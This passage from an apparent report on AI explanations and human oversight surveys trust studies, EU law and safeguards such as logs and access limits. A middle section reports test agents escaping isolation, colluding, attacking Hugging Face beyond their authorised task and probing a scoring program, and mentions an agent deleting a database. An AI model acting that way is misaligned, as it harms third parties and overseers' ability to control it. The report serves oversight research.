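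Other research on language models fits this pattern. A study summarised in *PaperTrail* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check reduced over-reliance. Inconsistencies in an answer also alerted people that it might be unreliable, and a system could point these out itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes explanations of a verdict from explanations of why the model is uncertain about it. From the second kind, the officer might learn that two road reports disagree about the southern bridge. Unlike a confidence score of 62%, this gives him something specific to check.

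### What readers notice in a chain of reasoning

Sometimes a person can check only the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to read one moral judgment each. A language model had reasoned from a picture and a short description of a situation to judge whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and damaged the rest by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error and how far they would trust the system to make similar judgments, on a scale from 1 to 7.

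| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction added | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| A detail invented | 66.3% | 2.22 |

When there was no error, 15.5% of people still reported one. The missing step raised that figure by only about 24 percentage points, even though the question prompted people to look for a problem. People who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system, and they reported fewer errors.

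Confident wording such as "definitely" or "it is evident that" made people less likely to notice errors, but their reported trust stayed about the same, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect. Moral questions are a hard case because people can't look up the answer, and each participant saw only one example. But an officer may find omissions even harder to notice, because a model's argument about the bridges can seem complete without mentioning that the order of the list affected the choice.

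### Explanations from a teammate

In most of these experiments, the AI gave advice and a person made the decision. An AI teammate also acts, so its colleagues may want an explanation of something it has already done. In *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels in human-AI teams*, Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2024) varied how much an AI teammate explained and how independently it acted. Participants rated the agent that explained less as more trustworthy and more competent.

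The researchers also held design sessions in which participants discussed what they would want from such a teammate. What they wanted explained, and when, depended on what the team needed to know. This may explain the ratings, since people don't usually expect a competent colleague to justify routine work, and an agent that keeps doing so takes up their attention. However, the ratings measure trust, and people wouldn't necessarily have made better use of the agent they trusted more.

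The effect of an explanation on trust also depends on what the agent is explaining. In *I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain*, Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment with 156 people about human and AI teammates that had done something questionable. An explanation increased trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed an order, but reduced trust in one that had lied. Disobedience can have a good reason that the person giving the order didn't know about, such as a bridge that collapsed overnight. An explanation of a lie confirms that the agent was willing to deceive its team, and it comes from the same agent that lied. Lower trust may then be the right response, so it would be a mistake to judge explanations by how much trust they produce.

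Researchers have begun to measure these effects separately in more realistic work. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) examined how the type of explanation affects people working with an autonomous system in a simulator. The study measured performance, workload, trust, preference and situation awareness (how well people keep track of what is going on). An explanation could easily improve one and worsen another. For example, a pilot might prefer a detailed explanation but miss a warning light while reading it.

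*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* describes a related experiment in which people diagnosed spacecraft faults with help from an AI agent. They did much worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the more advanced explanations also helped most in those cases. This suggests that a system could keep its explanations short for routine faults and give more detail when the diagnosis is uncertain.

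The most detailed record of skilled people working with language-model teammates comes from trivia tournaments. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players competed in teams that drafted AI agents from a pool of 16. On some questions, an agent could answer for its team without asking, and the team lost points for a wrong answer. The players could control the agent only by muting it. On other questions, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two agents before giving a final answer.

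On the second kind of question, the players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always choosing the better of the two agents' answers would have given 77.6%, though nobody could do this in practice. Players rarely gave up a right answer for an agent's wrong one (1.7% of the time) and slightly more often kept a wrong answer when an agent had the right one (3.9%). But when one of the two agents agreed with their wrong answer, they failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time.

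Explanations seem to have played a small part in teams' decisions to revise their answers. An observer watched the recordings and counted the reasons teams mentioned when they revised an answer. Teams mentioned agreement between the agents in 54.8% of cases, their own knowledge in 35.0%, and an explanation in only 4.4%. An explanation might still influence people who don't mention it, just as the position of the stockings influenced people who didn't mention it. When explanations cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often.

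Players also tended to trust the wrong features of an explanation. The best signs that an agent was right were that a language model judged it to have understood the question and reasoned coherently. Players were more likely to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question. Only one feature, whether the explanation rested on evidence in the question, ranked highly both as a sign that the agent was right and as a predictor of players' choices. A quotation helps people check an answer if they compare it with the question, but it can also just make an explanation look well supported.

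Players learned from experience. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% by the end. They were worse at deciding when to let an agent act alone. Muting agents helped eight of the nine teams, but 73% of muting decisions came later than they should have, often after the agent had already lost the team points.

### Skilled people and current agents

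Bansal and colleagues' participants spent about 13 minutes judging reviews and earned $3.35 on average. They had no professional knowledge to apply and little reason beyond the bonus to care about the result. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people hired through online job platforms gained less from AI than other participants did. Experiments that recruit this way may therefore underestimate how much professionals can gain.

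Professionals also make different mistakes. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, compared seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then decided. The combination beat both the clinicians and the AI in three of the seven. Their condition for this is close to the arithmetic of the invented example. If people never reject an answer on which they and the AI agree, two things must be true:

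- when people keep their own answer against the AI's, they are right more often than wrong
- when people switch to the AI's answer, they are right more often than wrong

In a study of knee scans, 12 radiologists met only the second condition. When they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. They scored 76% before seeing the AI's answer and 77% afterwards, while the AI alone scored 80%. In a study of colorectal lesions, endoscopists who disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. The endoscopists scored 77% alone, the AI scored 73% alone, and the two together scored 80%.

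Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians relied on the AI too little in all four failures. Clinicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice far more often than they gave up a right answer for wrong advice. Among the radiologists, the first happened 238 times and the second 21 times. The researchers instead describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

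The trivia players also under-relied more than they over-relied. In both cases, people answered before seeing the AI's answer, which may have made them reluctant to change their own. Jain and colleagues mention answering first as a way to reduce over-reliance. It seems likely to increase under-reliance too, so a team would need to know which problem it has before adopting this procedure. For experts who dismiss good advice, even a persuasive explanation might improve the score.

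The AI systems have also changed. Bansal and colleagues used small language models that sorted reviews and answered multiple-choice questions. The trivia agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the best agent got about 80% of the questions right. Current agents are much more capable and often work for hours on a task with no fixed list of answers. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer gives the right one, but an officer who finds an error in an agent's plan still has to find a better plan.

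Most of the evidence that a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone also comes from choices between fixed options. In the 2024 review, the average effect for those tasks was *g* = −0.27. For tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, it was 0.19, which was not clearly different from zero. Drafting a plan or writing code with an agent is more like the second group, so the negative average may not apply to it.

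The tendency to accept fluent arguments, however, will probably carry over to work with current agents. People showed it with two-sentence arguments for logic questions in 2021 and with language models' reasoning in the later fact-checking study. Current agents write longer and better arguments, and people have less chance of redoing the work. When an agent does in two days what would take a person six months, its colleagues can check only a small part of it. An explanation that identifies the few facts the result depends on, and where to find them, should be more useful to them than it was to people judging beer reviews.

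People also find it harder to improve on a system as its errors become rarer. Suppose an agent is right on 990 of 1,000 recommendations. A reviewer who catches all 10 errors but also rejects 2% of the right recommendations, about 20, leaves the team with a lower score than the agent alone. But that score counts every mistake equally. If sending a convoy over a weak bridge is 50 times as bad as needlessly rejecting a good route, catching 10 such errors makes up for 500 needless rejections, far more than the reviewer's 20.

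## Oversight and responsibility when the reasons are uncertain

Someone has to decide which of an agent's recommendations to approve, and take responsibility for those that turn out badly. The officer at the Army workshop worried about having to do this without the AI's reasons. How much he should worry depends on what he or his commander would use the reasons for.

### What supervisors use reasons for

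A supervisor uses an agent's reasons to decide whether to approve an action. An unfaithful reason does little harm if staff can check the recommendation, but more if the approval depends on what the agent is trying to do. Suppose an agent asks for access to a live database to correct a date format. The supervisor can check that the format is wrong, but she is also giving the agent access to the database, and what it does there depends on its actual aim. She can also make a mistake by turning one approval into standing permission, since good arguments for past actions don't show how the agent will choose the next one.

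During an act, she uses reasons to decide whether to stop it. Suppose the system suddenly reroutes the lead trucks and explains that the road ahead is blocked. If *p* is the chance that something is wrong, *H* the cost of letting a faulty act continue and *C* the cost of halting a sound one, she should halt the trucks when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*H* + *C*)

If a needless halt wastes ten minutes and a wrong turn loses ten hours, she should halt the trucks whenever *p*, the probability of a wrong turn, is above 10/610, or about 1.6%. Suppose her initial estimate is 10%, and the system would give a reassuring reason 95% of the time when all is well and 80% of the time when something is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a reassuring reason lowers her estimate only to about 8.6%, so she should still halt them. An unfaithful reason does harm if she believes it and lets them drive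 on. An alarming reason is more useful. If the agent writes that it is going beyond its instructions, she should stop it, even if that explanation is incomplete.

An unfaithful reason probably does the most damage after an accident, when people look for the cause to prevent a repeat. If they believe a false one, they will fix the wrong thing. If Replit's engineers had accepted that their agent deleted the database because it panicked at empty query results, they might have worked on how it handles empty results.

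People affected by a decision also want reasons. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because of her debts. She spends a year paying them off and applies again, but she is refused again because the model had based both refusals on the informal wording of her applications. Because of the false reason, she lost a year and couldn't object to the real one. Giving her a false reason would have wronged her even if the refusal was correct. If the real reason was her religion, the false one would also have hidden discrimination.

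### Finding out why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, investigating the agents' motives. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they learned. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

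The investigators couldn't ask the agents why they had acted as they did, because about 95% of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had since shut down, even for its own researchers. They worked instead from what the agents had written at the time. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, though some of these records were unreliable. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

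Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used other AI agents to read them. These AI readers labelled the motives expressed by 100 attackers that had joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several motives.

| Motive expressed in the reasoning | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored the exercises, or gaining access to it | 97 |
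| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Doing a job that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI readers had to pick one main motive, they chose the scoring program for around 60% of the attackers, and solutions or records of other attempts for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the scoring worked, rather than at stealing answers.

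The agents' actions support this. Many were already confident that their exercises were impossible, as an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's are, so they had little use for a stolen solution. Within hours of making contact, they had also worked out how to generate the codes that count as proof of success. They didn't submit the codes because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them, although OpenAI wasn't running that check. One of the leading agents hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the exercises, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. That fits its stated reason, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

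The reasoning also doesn't read like an attempt to look good. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, which makes such admissions more believable.

Wijk and colleagues are nevertheless cautious about the labels, which they had no time to check in detail. They think the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. The AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One reader described a malicious change that an agent had proposed to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. A second reader reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated its seriousness. Another reader invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators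 noticed no deliberate lying, but weren't confident they would have detected it.

Even a perfect reading of the transcripts could have missed a cause. Of the 533 agents that were already exchanging messages some hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, often without much thought about whether it would help with their own exercises. They may have joined because others did and then written down a purpose that made sense of it, much as the shoppers explained their choice of stockings. To test this, researchers would need the model so they could rerun the same agents with messages that never mentioned Hugging Face.

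The inquiry also addressed only part of why the behaviour occurred, because its agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen in training. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another, but the investigators couldn't pursue this. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

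Six days of work and about $400,000 worth of AI use produced a plausible account of the agents' purposes, with moderate confidence. Few teams could spend that much time and money on an ordinary mistake. Some causes were easier to establish because they didn't depend on anyone's motives. Impossible exercises led agents to look for ways to cheat, and a shared software store allowed them to find one another. OpenAI can fix both problems without determining which motive came first.

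### What European law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some legal right to an explanation when an automated system turns them down. They can demand meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this right on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk.

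The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might. If the agency objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court handling the case, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

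The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be faithful, and a language model's self-explanation can be clear and sensible without being faithful. The Court's suggestion about different data is easier to follow, because a bank can rerun an application with a higher income and report what changed. If the model wrote that a higher income would have led to approval, the bank could test that claim and then pass it on, but the evidence would come from the test.

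The EU's AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives people the right to ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that the organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when a human made the final decision.

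| Provision | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026, on a plain reading |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 to their current dates. It set no separate date for Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, provisions without their own date still apply from 2 August 2026, so Article 86 seems to apply already. It may have little effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the same regulation postponed most of the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

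A self-explanation alone would probably not satisfy any of these articles. Under Article 13, the developer would presumably have to tell users how far they can trust the system's explanations of itself. A fluent explanation may even encourage the over-reliance that Article 14 warns about. Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the organisation. A loan officer who assessed an application herself can give her own reasons and describe what the system contributed. If she only approved the system's answer, the main elements of the decision are whatever led the system to that answer, and she may not know them.

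The EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to order the companies it supervises to explain their AI systems, and makes them liable to fines for incorrect or misleading information. A company that passed on its model's account of itself without checking it could therefore be fined if the account was wrong. These rules don't help the officer, because the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

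### Whether tested accuracy is enough

Some philosophers think people who demand reasons from AI are asking for the wrong thing. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out their case before arguing against it. Alex London points out that doctors have often used treatments without understanding why they work. If a hospital chose a less accurate system because it could explain its decisions, more patients would go undiagnosed. London also asks why AI should meet a higher standard than people, who explain their own decisions imperfectly. Maya Krishnan argues that people can detect discrimination from the pattern of a system's decisions without knowing how it makes them.

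Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that people can justifiably believe a system's results if a reliable process produced them. Reliability, in their sense, requires more than a good test score. A system that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a test, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

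Buijsman replies that a system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the final decisions, because a person usually decides what to do with the system's output. In one study of 181 recruiters, those helped by a system that was right 85% of the time did worse than those helped by one that was right 75% of the time, apparently because they made less effort. He also argues that mistakes last longer without reasons, because applicants can't challenge reasoning that nobody can show them, and developers can't make a targeted repair if they don't know why a system failed.

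He concedes that in most experiments, current methods of explaining AI did little to improve people's decisions. He thinks this is because the methods do little to help people understand the system. He also admits that targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because developers can do little to a model except retrain it. If an opaque system still produced better results after all this, he would have no objection to it based on results. But he thinks people should also be able to argue their own case and plan their lives around rules they know, even if that didn't improve the results.

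Another objection comes from the role of reasons in law. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, agree that reasons matter but don't think a machine's explanations can serve the same purposes. Requiring a judge or an official to give reasons makes her more careful, because other people will assess what she writes. It also shows respect for the person affected and gives that person something to appeal against. A model isn't under the same pressure to be careful. The three conclude that machine explanations fail both the decision-maker and the person affected, yet are very good at making people trust the system. They consider this combination dangerous and urge regulators to reconsider their reliance on such explanations. The worry seems to apply even more to language models' self-explanations than to the explanation tools of 2023, since developers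 train models on people's preferences between replies.

The case for accuracy is strongest when the same kind of decision comes up thousands of times and somebody eventually learns the right answer, as with many medical scans. An AI teammate's work is rarely so repetitive, and its results are often harder to judge.

A supervisor also can't always tell from a good score how an agent earned it. Because OpenAI wasn't checking how agents had obtained their codes, any of them could have earned a perfect score by submitting the code they had worked out. A supervisor who looked only at the results would have thought the agent was exceptionally skilled. Durán and Jongsma could answer that such a score doesn't make an agent reliable in their sense. But then a supervisor has to know something about *how* an agent gets its results before calling it reliable, and that is much of what the other side wants.

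People make up reasons, as language models do, but their colleagues can check those reasons against records and later conduct. An organisation that wants similar safeguards for an AI teammate has to build them.

### Working without trusted reasons

#### Outputs that people can check

A team can require an agent to provide evidence that someone can check, such as the page with the bridge's weight limit or a test that the new code passes. This works well when a supervisor has to approve work beforehand and mainly needs to know whether the answer is right.

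For a large body of work, she can check only a sample. If a fraction *f* of the agent's actions are faulty, a random sample of *n* will include at least one faulty action with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Checking a random sample of an agent's changes is likely to turn up common faults, but it will probably miss a rare one, even if that fault is disastrous. Suppose an agent makes 5,000 changes and 2% are faulty. A sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one faulty change. If only one of the 5,000 is faulty, but it deletes the customer records, the same sample has a 2% chance of including it.

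#### Action logs

An action log records, in order, each command an agent ran, each file it opened and each message it sent. Software that the agent can't alter should write the log. The log helps a supervisor stop an agent midway and narrows the search for a cause afterwards, but it doesn't show why the agent acted. If a log shows that a query came back empty just before an agent deleted a database, the empty result may have prompted the deletion. The team can test that by running the agent again on a copy of the database.

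Logs also become too long to read, as the Hugging Face investigators found. So a team has to choose in advance which events should alert a person, such as an agent using a login that nobody gave it.

#### Limits on delegation

A supervisor can restrict what an agent is able to do, and she doesn't need its reasons for actions it can't take. She can let it propose deletions but not carry them out, give it a login that works only on a copy of the data, or cap its spending. These limits reduce the worst harm the agent can do, whatever its motives, so they help most with the rare disasters that sampling misses.

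Software has to enforce the limits, because agents don't always follow instructions. The ExploitGym agents had instructions to use only one specified weakness in one program. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task but did it anyway. Software limits can also fail, as OpenAI's attempt to keep the agents apart did, so a team shouldn't depend on a single one. Tight limits also make an agent less useful. The board at Army Cyber Command could start with tight limits and relax them for one type of task at a time, as results come in.

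#### A person who can justify the decision

Buijsman's own proposal is to give AI a part in which a person can still explain the final decision without referring to the AI. He gives three examples:

- A system for suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and which tests to run next. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the tests.
- In a Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, and if either flags it, the patient goes for further tests.
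- At a health insurer, a system automatically approves claims that it scores highly. An employee judges the rest without AI help, so a person has reasons for every refusal.

Screening of this kind depends on the two readers making different mistakes. If each misses 20% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), but if the same cancers are hard for both, they could miss up to 20%. Referring a patient when either reader flags the scan can also produce more false alarms than one reader would. The insurer's arrangement works because a wrongly approved claim costs only money. An army couldn't automatically approve routes that a system scored highly, because a wrong approval could send trucks over a weak bridge.

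For the convoy, a named officer could write the case for the northern road from the engineers' reports, the map and the fuel figures, without citing the system's recommendation. If he couldn't make the case, he wouldn't sign. He could still use the system to suggest roads he hadn't considered. But he might build a case for whatever the system had recommended, as people did for photographs they hadn't chosen. To guard against this, a colleague who hasn't seen the recommendation could choose a road first. This takes time, but it is a better check than a second signature.

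When an agent finishes six months' worth of work in two days, nobody can justify that work in this way. The person in charge can still justify delegating it by pointing to the tests the agent had passed and the limits on what it could do, and her superiors can hold her accountable for that decision. This justification is less satisfactory for someone harmed by the agent's work, because it explains why she trusted the agent with the work but not why the agent treated that person as it did. The organisation would therefore do better to leave decisions about particular people, such as those about loans and benefits, to someone who can give her own reasons.
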